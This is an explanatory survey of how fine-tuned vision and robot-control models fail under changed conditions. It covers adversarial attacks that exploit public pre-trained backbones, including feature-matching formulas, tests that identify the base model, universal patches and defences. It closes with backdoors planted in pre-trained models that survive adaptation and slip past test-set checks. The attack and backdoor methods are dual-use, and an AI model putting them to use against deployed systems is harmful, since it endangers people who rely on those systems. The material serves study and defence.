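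*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural variants. Most of this robustness disappeared when the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Training a new last layer on frozen features raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the variants fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Freezing the copied layers limits the damage from fine-tuning, as Kumar and colleagues argue, but the new last layer can still favour patterns that hold only in the new training data.

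The gains seem to come mainly from the training pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with standard classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet pictures. Both were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's models, which had learned from far more varied data. Effective robustness also depends on which pictures count as ordinary. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites work in which CLIP's advantage over other models disappeared once researchers counted a second collection, besides ImageNet, as ordinary.

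If CLIP does well because its training data covered the new conditions, it should do badly on conditions the data did not cover. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is a good test because the training data contained almost no similar images. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. It also did poorly at telling apart aircraft variants and car models, a task close to what a military recognition system has to do. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP improved on standard models under natural shifts but generally not under the other changes in the paper's benchmark.

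### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Developers still want to fine-tune, because it makes a model much better at the task in hand. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep most of the original robustness. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average each weight with its original value:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight.

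With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the two. These are their results for a large CLIP model:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| New last layer on frozen features | 85.2% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
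| Average of original and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Averaging thus beat full fine-tuning even on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights normally gives a result no better than guessing. It probably works here because fine-tuning starts from the original model and stays in a region of good solutions around it. Wortsman and colleagues also found that the original model was more confident than a model with a retrained last layer on the changed pictures, and less confident on ImageNet. When the two are combined, each therefore tends to determine the prediction on the data where it is more often right.

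The method also raised scores under changed conditions on two of the *WILDS* tasks, by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs. The original CLIP scored below 30% on both, so the method can work even when the pre-trained model is poor at the task. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification, but military systems usually also have to find the object in the picture.

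They also fine-tuned the same model with two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The two versions differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy, but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift. A developer who tests only on familiar pictures could easily pick the more brittle version.

### Image recognition in 2025 and 2026

Weight averaging remains a strong method. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) tested it on a smaller CLIP model, using ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on these sets from 62.6% to 60.4%, while averaging raised it to 66.6%. Three other fine-tuning methods reached between 64.7% and 65.5%. However, the original model and all of these adapted models scored about 0% on adversarial examples.

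Another approach adjusts the model during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) raised CLIP's average accuracy on four ImageNet variants from 57.2% to 70.7%, including a rise from 47.8% to 73.0% on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 66.7% to 74.9%, so some of the gain is general improvement. Adjustment in the field creates a new problem for weapons, because an opponent who controls what the camera sees can influence it.

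Older tests have also become less informative. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital defects to ImageNet pictures, and for years it was the standard test of whether a model could cope with unfamiliar distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that today's models train on web pictures that already contain such defects. A high score may therefore show only that a model has seen similar distortions in training.

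Li and colleagues' replacement for ImageNet-C has six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models on 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". Many models that scored about equally on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. They also asked 19 people to classify the pictures after looking at each for 2.5 seconds, and the best models matched or beat the best human participant.

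The best models are therefore no longer brittle on these distortions when compared with people. It's less clear how far this result extends to finer distinctions, such as between two types of tank, because the test used only broad classes.

### Robots in changed scenes

A robot acts on what it sees, so one error can affect everything that follows. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "put the cream cheese on the bowl". Several models now succeed at these tasks almost every time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests whether they still succeed when the scene changes.

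Some odd failures showed the need for such a test. When the researchers removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still made the grasping motion. It made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with meaningless text. When they moved the object, the arm reached for where the object had usually been during training.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 22 changes made before the task starts. The researchers may move or recolour the object, add a similar one beside it, partly hide it, shift the camera, blur the image, misalign the gripper, delay the robot's control signals or reword the instruction. Another 20 happen during the task. The object or its container may move as the arm approaches, a camera may cut out, the light may change, or the robot may repeat an old command or drop what it is carrying. The goal stays the same and remains achievable, which the team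 checked in six rounds of review.

The study tested 17 control models on eight tasks. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Three are world-action models, which also use predictions of how the scene will develop, and two use training methods meant to improve robustness. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Type | No change | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
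|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Vision-language-action | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-language-action | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Vision-language-action | 89.2% | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four task sets together | Vision-language-action | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | Vision-language-action | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |
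| UniVLA | Vision-language-action | 92.1% | 52.9% | 61.0% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |
| π0-FAST | Vision-language-action | 80.4% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| X-VLA | Vision-language-action | 95.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Vision-language-action | 90.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | Vision-language-action | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
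| Cosmos Policy | World-action | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | World-action | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | World-action | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Anchor-Align | Robustness-oriented | 91.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | Robustness-oriented | 87.9% | 54.8% | 60.1% |

Every model's score fell by at least 16 percentage points when conditions changed. A high score on the unchanged tasks did not guarantee a high score on the changed ones. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy were almost equal on the unchanged tasks but 15 points apart when the scene was changed before the task began. OpenVLA-OFT+ had extra training on altered scenes from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, yet did no better than the version without it. The two robustness-oriented models did not do notably better than the others.

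The averages combine changes of very different difficulty. Rewording the instruction made little difference to most models. But with a fixed delay or altered control timing, 15 of the 17 models succeeded at most 5% of the time. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded 71.7% and 86.7% of the time.

Results for a change made before the task don't predict results for the same kind of change during it. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the researchers had moved the container or plate beforehand, but in 29.2% when they moved it after the robot had picked up the object. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came during the task. The earlier camera changes may have been harder to handle because they lasted throughout the task, whereas some of the later ones were brief.

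New information sometimes lowered success rates. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of attempts when an obstacle appeared in its path, but in 50.0% when the researchers briefly froze its camera images just before the obstacle appeared. The unfamiliar view may have disrupted it more than the obstacle. Pausing after a change helped four of the five models tested this way, adding between 19 and 28 points. A missile close to its target can't pause as a robot arm usually can.

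Combinations of changes can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. The model π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of attempts when the container or plate moved and in 65.3% when the object dropped. When both happened, it succeeded in 22.9% of attempts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two problems caused failures independently (0.769 × 0.653 ≈ 0.50).

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a more dramatic result that should be interpreted more cautiously. Changing an object's colour and altering how it fits into its container each reduced success modestly, but making both changes cut five models' success rates to between 9% and 13%. All five rates are close to one in eight, and there were eight tasks, so the models may have succeeded at one task and failed at the other seven. In that case, the result could reflect how the combined changes affected those particular scenes.

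Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Fine-tuning π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 without raised its average success rate from 47.9% to 70.1% on the same kinds of change in tasks left out of the training. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with shifted cameras. Such training is useful when a developer knows what kind of change to expect. All the tests took place in simulation, so they don't measure the effect of differences between simulated and real conditions, which also cause problems in radar recognition.

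### Why a weak model can look stable

Comparing scores before and after a change can favour bad models. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* for software that predicts where road users will go. They divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in several ways, each keeping one kind of scene out of training, such as unusual road layouts or situations with a high risk of collision. They trained each model from scratch for every division, so their results concern measurement more than the benefits of pre-training.

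Each model gets two scores. The quality score compares its errors with those of a naive model that uses only a vehicle's own past path, with no information about the road or other traffic. The stability score compares its errors with the same model's errors under an ordinary random split of the scenes. For both scores, a value above 1 means the model did better than the reference.

The naive model did very well on stability. Error was measured as the distance between a vehicle's real final position and the nearest of six predictions. For unusual road layouts, the naive model's error fell from 8.04 metres in familiar scenes to 7.68 metres in unfamiliar ones, while the error of Wayformer, a much better model, rose from 2.72 to 2.93 metres. The naive model scored 1.19 for stability and Wayformer 0.89, even though the naive model's error in the unfamiliar scenes was more than twice Wayformer's.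 Navarro and colleagues write that a weak model can degrade little because it "had little to lose".

Comparing models only by how much they degrade can also mislead. In the high-risk scenes, the share of AutoBot's predictions that came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose from 2.2% to 3.2%, an increase of about 45%. Wayformer's share rose from 5.2% to 6.6%, an increase of 27%. AutoBot's performance fell more in relative terms but was still about twice as good on this measure. An army that chose a detector based only on how much accuracy it loses in snow could get one that is poor in all weather.

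### Is broader pre-training curing brittleness?

The strongest evidence that broad pre-training may help models cope with unfamiliar conditions comes from *LAION-C*, where the best models did as well as people on distortions that their training data hardly contained. CLIP's results on the ImageNet variants are weaker evidence, because web pictures include many drawings, paintings and odd views. In those cases, broad pre-training may work by making fewer conditions unfamiliar, which helps with snow or fog but less with radar images or with vehicles that seldom appear in public photographs.

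The robot results are recent and include models with broad pre-training on images and text, so they are a reason not to assume that the problem is nearly solved. Many of the changes that defeated these models were in timing, camera position or movement during the task, which a test with still pictures does not include. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about systems that learn by trial and error in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They list five parts of such a system that can change, including what it observes and how its chosen actions are carried out. Each study they selected tested changes in only some of these parts, and the ranking of methods depended on which part changed. They conclude that a claim of robustness should specify which changes it covers.

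Benchmarks can exaggerate brittleness too. *WILDS* includes only changes that caused large drops in performance, and ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular network got wrong. The hardest level of each *LAION-C* distortion is meant to be so severe that either people or a standard model can only guess. None of these scores estimates how often a system would fail in ordinary use, which also depends on how common each change is.

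An opponent can affect how often a change occurs. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, altered timing stopped most of the models almost completely, but it has a limited effect on the average score because it is only one of 22 changes made before the task. An opponent who could cause such a delay in a real system, perhaps by interfering with a radio link, would keep doing it. Even a model's worst score covers only the changes that the benchmark's designers thought of.

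## Laboratory attacks that use the public pre-trained model

An attacker can look for any change to the input that makes a model fail, including changes that a benchmark doesn't test. If the developer copied most of the model's layers from a public model, the attacker can download those layers and use them to search for such a change without access to the finished model.

Wang and colleagues published the first extensive study of this problem in 2018, and many later attacks use some version of their idea. Their attacker has the complete pre-trained model and knows which layers the developer froze, but can't see the downstream model's weights or training data. Unlike someone who plants a backdoor, this attacker leaves the public model untouched and prepares an altered picture on a private copy. The downstream model receives the picture only once, so limiting queries would not prevent the attack.

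Making the pre-trained model proprietary might not help much either, because an attacker could pose as an ordinary customer to get a copy. An army could train its own model and share it with nobody, but it would then need the large dataset that transfer learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Matching another picture's features

The attacker starts with a source picture xₛ, such as a photograph of a tank, and a target picture xₜ from the class that the model should wrongly report, such as a bus. Let T(x) be the list of numbers that layer K of the pre-trained model produces for a picture x. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

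minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖, with d(x′, xₛ) < P.

The first expression is the distance between the two lists of numbers, so the attacker tries to make the altered picture of the tank look like the bus to the network from layer K onwards. The function d measures how visibly the altered picture differs from the original, and P is the perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues measure d with an index that compares brightness, contrast and patterns among neighbouring pixels. The index is 0 for identical pictures and can rise to 1.

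If the developer froze the first K layers, the downstream model computes exactly the same T. Each later layer receives only the output of the layer before it. So if T(x′) equals T(xₜ), every later layer produces the same output for both pictures, and the model gives them the same label. This holds whatever the later layers have learned, so the attacker doesn't need to know their weights. Some networks have shortcuts that skip layers, but the argument still applies if one treats each shortcut and the layers it skips as a single block.

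The budget usually prevents a perfect match, but a near match can be enough. The margin theorem of Nern and colleagues, which can guarantee that small changes in a picture's features won't change its label, also helps the attacker. In the earlier two-class example, the label could not change unless the features moved by more than 2. If the target picture of a bus has the same margin, the model will label as a bus any picture whose features are within 2 of the target's.

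This method needs a target picture to imitate, even for a non-targeted attack. Wang and colleagues therefore tried five target pictures from different classes for each source picture and kept the closest match.

### Success rates and frozen layers

The team built four downstream models, choosing for each the transfer method that gave the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures. They then attacked each model with 1,000 randomly chosen source pictures. Each alteration took about two minutes to compute on one graphics card.

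| Task | Frozen layers | Ordinary accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 types of traffic sign | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 types of flower | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

For faces and irises, the attacker had an exact copy of everything except the output layer. For traffic signs, the developer had retrained the last six layers, so the attacker had to match the target picture at layer 10. This is harder because earlier layers respond to lines and edges, and imitating those takes more visible changes. For flowers, full fine-tuning had changed every layer, so the features the attacker matched differed slightly from those the downstream model used.

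The four tasks also differ in the number of classes, the network and the budget, so the table alone doesn't prove that the frozen layers caused the differences in results. Better evidence comes from attacks on different layers of the same model. On faces, targeted attacks succeeded at least 88.4% of the time when they matched features at layer 13 or later, but at most 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower at earlier and later layers.

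The perfect non-targeted score on irises is less impressive than it looks, because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that nearly any alteration caused an error. Attacks on it therefore succeeded almost every time, whichever layer they used.

Non-targeted attacks often worked even when targeted ones failed. However, Wang and colleagues altered image files directly and could change every pixel, whereas an opponent can usually alter only the vehicle and its surroundings. The researchers also judged by eye whether the changes were visible, but visibility matters less for paint on a tank than for a picture that a person will inspect.

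### Why ordinary attacks on the pre-trained model failed

A simpler approach is to alter a picture so that the pre-trained model gives it the wrong one of that model's own labels, and hope that the downstream model also gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues tried this with a leading white-box attack, and fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the downstream models.

They attribute the failure to the downstream model's new output layer. An ordinary attack pushes a picture across a boundary between two of the pre-trained model's classes, but the downstream model has different classes and boundaries. It does inherit the pre-trained model's features, so a successful attack has to target those. A developer who tests a downstream model only with ordinary adversarial examples made on the pre-trained model could therefore wrongly conclude that the downstream model is safe.

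### Why developers with little data are most exposed

The flower results suggest freezing fewer layers as a defence, but a developer needs enough data to retrain the layers that are no longer frozen. With 90 pictures of each person, the face model still reached 98.00% accuracy when an extra layer was retrained. With 50 pictures of each, freezing 13 layers instead of 15 cut accuracy from 97.69% to 19.1%.

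Having little data therefore pushes developers towards the method most vulnerable to attack. Full fine-tuning reached only 75.85% accuracy on faces, even with 90 pictures of each person. Wang and colleagues also note that many software libraries used frozen features by default.

The size of this drop may not be typical. In this type of network, training had to adjust about 120 million weights in the two extra layers using only 3,250 pictures. Many newer networks have no layers that large. But the general problem is very relevant to armed forces because they are short of labelled pictures.

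### Identifying the pre-trained model

The attack requires the attacker to know which public model the developer used. Wang and colleagues found a way to test this when the developer had trained only the output layer. Such a model computes its class scores as

scores = W × features + b,

where W and b are the output layer's weights and fixed offsets. For each candidate public model, the attacker makes a picture whose features in that model are all close to zero. If the guess is right, only b remains, and its values turn out to be nearly equal. If the guess is wrong, the features are not close to zero and the scores vary widely.

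They measured the variation with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. In tests on seven downstream models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for every wrong one. The method could also distinguish two versions of the same Google model. It didn't identify the pre-trained model behind the traffic-sign or flower classifiers, where the developer had retrained more layers.

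This test needs ten queries per candidate and access to the scores for all classes, which an opponent is unlikely to have for a weapon. But the developer may have disclosed the model's name, or the opponent may try the few popular models.

### Models built from commercial tutorials

Wang and colleagues also followed transfer learning tutorials for three widely used products and attacked the resulting models. The Google Cloud ML tutorial used frozen features to recognise five types of flower, and attacks on that model succeeded 96.5% of the time. Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning by default, but when the team switched to frozen features, attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time.

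The third tutorial, for the PyTorch library, built a classifier for ants and bees. Attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time with frozen features and 87.4% with full fine-tuning. The 87.4% figure conflicts with the flower results, where full fine-tuning made targeted attacks almost useless. The researchers think the tutorial's training was so short and gentle that it barely changed the weights. A developer who chooses full fine-tuning can therefore still end up with nearly the same features as the public model. The ant and bee figures may be high partly because, with only two classes, any error counted as a targeted success.

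The team built all of these models itself, did not attack any customer's system, and notified researchers at the three companies before publishing. The tests showed that the recommended methods were vulnerable, but did not measure how often attacks would work on finished products such as phone apps.

### Defences and their costs

The first defence that Wang and colleagues tested deletes random pixels from each picture before classifying it. The model does this three times and takes a majority vote. The second retrains all the layers so that the model still classifies the training pictures correctly, but its features differ from the public model's by at least a set amount. These are the results for faces:

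| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Deleting about 40% of pixels | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Retraining to change the features | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |

Deleting pixels requires no retraining, so a developer can add this defense to a model already in use. But it was unusable for irises, where deleting 2% of pixels cut accuracy on unattacked pictures to 51.93%. An attacker who expects the defense can also include random deletions when preparing the picture, which makes the alteration more likely to work after pixels are deleted.

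Retraining worked better. For iris recognition, it cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 12.6% and raised ordinary accuracy from 88.27% to 91.0%. It also prevented the test from identifying the pre-trained model. However, training the face model took about two hours instead of several minutes. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily bypass this defence, because reproducing the retrained model would require the developer's data. But they tested it only against attackers who kept using the original public model. An opponent with pictures similar to the developer's might do better.

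Neither defence did much against non-targeted attacks, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time on faces and irises. In a weapon, these defences might make it harder to get a bus labelled as a tank, but they would do little to stop an attacker from making the system fail to recognise a tank.

The researchers also suggested training several models from different public pre-trained models and combining their outputs by vote, but did not test this. They cited work in which attackers with full access fooled every model in such a group at once.

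### Attacks without a picture of the target

Wang and colleagues' attack needs at least one picture from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Rezaei and Liu (2019) removed this requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. Their attack relies on the last layer adding up weighted features, which means one very large feature can outweigh all the others.

Suppose a downstream model has two classes, and the weights for one feature are 0.03 for the first class and 0.02 for the second. If the attacker sets that feature to 1,000 and the others to zero, the scores are 30 and 20. The softmax function, which turns scores into confidences, then gives the first class a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or more than 99.99%. If the feature were set to 24, close to the average for the largest feature in a normal face picture, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.48 and the confidence only about 56%.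 The attacker doesn't know which class will get the higher score, but can try one feature after another.

Rezaei and Liu tested such an attack on a public face recognition model adapted to recognise five people. About 88% of their attack pictures made the model name one of the five with more than 99% confidence. Ordinary photographs of strangers did so 12.6% of the time. The attack needed about 48 pictures on average to make the model name each of the five at least once. The same pictures can be used against any model built on that public one.

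Adding a "none of these" class did not stop the attacks, which still succeeded 78% of the time in one comparison. More training examples for that class reduced the success rate to 41%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy to about 88%. A check for abnormally large features worked much better. The largest feature value in any normal face picture was about 47, and when the attackers kept their feature values within 50, almost none of their pictures worked. Such a strict limit may also reject some genuine faces.

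These pictures did not have to look like anything in particular, and many started from a blank image. The attack therefore threatens a face or voice lock more than a system that looks for vehicles, because an opponent facing the vehicle system wants a real object to pass as something else.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the downstream classes, or even of how many there are. The attacker keeps the pre-trained model's original output layer and alters an ordinary picture to push it towards another of that layer's classes. The researchers tested this on a model with frozen features that sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range raised the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%.

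Random noise of the same size raised the error rate to 44.38%, so about half of the increase did not depend on a carefully designed attack. The attack's success is also surprising, because Wang and colleagues had almost no success using the pre-trained model's own labels. One likely reason is that their white-box attack was designed to find the smallest change that would fool the pre-trained model, while *Headless Horseman* used the largest change allowed and pushed the features further. Its downstream model was also much more sensitive to noise than most.

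### One alteration for many pictures and tasks

The attacks on ordinary pictures described so far compute a new alteration for each picture, which is impractical for an opponent who doesn't know what the camera will record. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, a method of searching for a single alteration that would work on many pictures and on any downstream task.

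A small network learns to produce the alteration from pictures that need not resemble the downstream data. It is trained to move each picture's features away from their original position and to change fine texture, which image networks rely on heavily. The alteration is either a faint pattern over the whole picture or a visible patch covering 3% of it.

They tested 14 methods of self-supervised pre-training, in which a model learns from unlabeled pictures. The downstream tasks included recognizing traffic signs and everyday objects. With models pre-trained on ImageNet, the faint pattern caused errors 67% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the pre-training method. The patch caused errors 91% to 95% of the time. In a separate comparison on six of these models, the faint pattern succeeded in 53% to 62% of cases, only slightly more than the best earlier attacks. The patch had a much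 larger advantage.

The patch attack is the most relevant to physical objects, because someone could in principle print the patch and attach it to a vehicle. But Zhou and colleagues pasted it digitally into the bottom right corner of each picture, always at the same size and orientation. A real patch would look smaller from farther away and might be out of view.

They also tried several defences. Adding random noise to pictures and removing some of the model's weights did not stop the attack. Adversarial training of the pre-trained model made the faint pattern slightly less effective, but only until the researchers made the pattern stronger. The training had no effect on the patch, as one would expect, because it was designed to defend against small changes to every pixel and a patch makes large changes to a few.

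### Targeted attacks on unknown tasks

AdvEncoder causes errors but doesn't control which ones. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. They choose one target picture and train a network to alter any other picture so that its features match the target's. The objective is close to that of Wang and colleagues, but the trained network can alter new pictures without a new search for each one.

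The attacker doesn't have to know the downstream classes, because the model will give the altered pictures the same label as the target picture. But the attacker can't predict that label if the target picture doesn't clearly belong to one of those classes. For example, an attacker who uses a picture of a bus can expect the label "bus" only from a model that recognises buses.

The main tests used ten small models pre-trained on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if the downstream model gave the altered picture the same label as the target picture. Average success over the ten models ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on which pictures the attacker trained on and which the downstream model classified. The average was lowest when the attacker trained on CIFAR-10 and the downstream model classified animal photographs, where success ranged from 21% to 98% across the ten models. When the attacker also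 trained on animal photographs, the average rose to 98%, so it helps the attacker to know what kind of picture the system will receive.

Lei and colleagues also attacked a version of CLIP, which is much closer to the models developers use now, with success rates from 68% to 100%. The attacks depended heavily on tailoring the alteration to each picture. In one set of tests on the small models, a single fixed alteration succeeded between 9% and 76% of the time on average, compared with almost 100% for tailored ones. A pattern painted on a vehicle is fixed, so the lower figures are a better guide to what an opponent could achieve with it, although they also come from digital tests.

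### How much protection fine-tuning gives

The flower and PyTorch experiments suggest that an attack's success depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and later studies are consistent with this. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six of their models on a new dataset, targeted attacks still succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time. The largest drop was from 99% to 71%, and most drops were tiny. Lei and colleagues think the pre-trained weights already suited the task so well that fine-tuning hardly changed them. Zhou and colleagues also found that their attack remained effective after full fine-tuning.

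Newer methods that adjust few weights may give even less protection. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and represent each as a list of numbers called a token. Their attack alters the picture so that its tokens point in a different direction from the original ones. The easiest layers to attack depended on the pre-training method. They were the first three in one model, the middle ones in another and the last two in a third, so the attack includes a search for the weakest layers.

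Across three pre-training methods, three ways of fine-tuning and ten datasets, the attack caused errors more than 90% of the time on average. Zheng and colleagues also found that methods such as LoRA, which train a few additional weights, left models more vulnerable to the attack than full fine-tuning did. LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning in Inkawhich's radar experiments, so it may help developers with little data avoid the loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw with small datasets, but their models could still be vulnerable to the attack. None of these researchers tested the attack on radar images.

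Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 models from 21 public ones and ran about 20,000 tests, each using one model to attack another built on the same public model. They varied whether the attacker knew three things about the target: whether the developer had trained all the layers or only the new ones, which dataset the developer had used, and how many new layers there were. Not knowing which layers the developer had trained reduced the attacks' success the most, followed by not knowing the dataset and then not knowing the number of new layers.

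Attacks built on substitute models succeeded nearly as often as white-box attacks when the target model's features were frozen, but were much less effective when all its layers had been trained. A simpler attack, which used only the public model and altered each picture to push its features away from their original position, worked better than attacks from nearly all the substitutes. An opponent may therefore gain little from reconstructing the developer's training.

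Two of the paper's stronger claims need qualification. Arakelyan and colleagues report that their simple attack beats a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only ten queries per picture and note that such methods often need at least 1,000. They also conclude that having the public model's weights is at least as useful as knowing everything else about the target's training, but the substitutes in that comparison came from the same public model, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker would do without that model.

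### When fine-tuning makes a model more robust

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that transfer learning can also make a model harder to attack. They compared models pre-trained on another dataset and fine-tuned on a small set of pictures with models trained on the same pictures from random weights. Their white-box attack changes every pixel in a single step, by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

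In one test, Zhang and colleagues adapted a model trained on photographs of house numbers to recognise handwritten digits. Under attack, it kept 84.96% accuracy, compared with 50.86% for a model trained from random weights. The benefit was especially clear with little data. With only 50 labelled digits and a smaller attack budget, the fine-tuned model was about 14 percentage points more accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra training data helps, and that fine-tuning makes the loss change less steeply when the picture changes, which weakens one-step attacks.

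Fine-tuned models did much worse when the adversarial examples came from the model they had started from. In another test, the researchers adapted a model from one set of handwritten digits to another, using just 74 labelled pictures. Adversarial examples made on the original model cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 17.53%, while a model trained from random weights stayed above 80%. This ordinary attack could succeed where Wang and colleagues' had failed because both models recognised the same ten digits and so had similar class boundaries.

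These adversarial examples, made with the original pre-trained model, were more effective than the direct white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker had full access to the fine-tuned model. Such an attacker could also use the original model, so the results of the one-step white-box attack overstate the fine-tuned model's robustness. An iterative attack such as projected gradient descent would be a harder test, but the study did not include one.

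Zhang and colleagues also compared two pre-trained models as starting points for the same digit task. The one trained on images more similar to the digits gave higher ordinary accuracy and more resistance to the direct attack, but adversarial examples made on it were also better at fooling the fine-tuned model. A developer who picks the public model closest to the task may therefore be giving an opponent the best available substitute for preparing attacks.

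## Experiments with tampered pre-trained models

An attacker who can alter a public model before developers download it, or slip material into its training data, can plant a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model err only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular sticker.

### Why tests miss a backdoor and adaptation may keep it

Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on a test set. If no test picture contains the trigger, a tampered model can score as well as an untampered one. If a sticker makes a detector label any tank as a truck, and one of 5,000 test pictures shows that sticker on a tank, the backdoor lowers measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

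Adaptation can leave the backdoor in place for a similar reason. Fine-tuning corrects errors on the developer's own pictures, but pictures without the trigger don't reveal the errors the backdoor causes. If the developer freezes the copied layers, the weights that respond to the trigger don't change. Retraining more layers may overwrite the backdoor by accident, but the developer needs enough data to do this without losing accuracy.

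### Backdoors in frozen layers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested whether a backdoor could survive transfer learning. They trained a model to recognise three types of American traffic sign and planted a backdoor triggered by a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they kept the layers that extract features and retrained the last three on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

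The Swedish model was right 74.9% of the time on signs without the square, slightly more often than a model adapted from an untampered original (72.7%). Its accuracy fell to 61.6% on signs with the square, while the untampered model's fell only to 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weak form. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor, which scored 68.3% on normal signs and 45.1% on signs with the square. The lower score on normal signs might have made a developer suspicious.

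Two years later, in *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) produced a much more reliable backdoor. It targeted a class that the pre-trained model did not yet have, such as a person whom a face recognition model had never seen. It stayed dormant until a developer added that class, so no test of the original model's answers could reveal it. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the picture.

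| Task | Success with trigger | Ordinary accuracy, tampered original | Ordinary accuracy, honest original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

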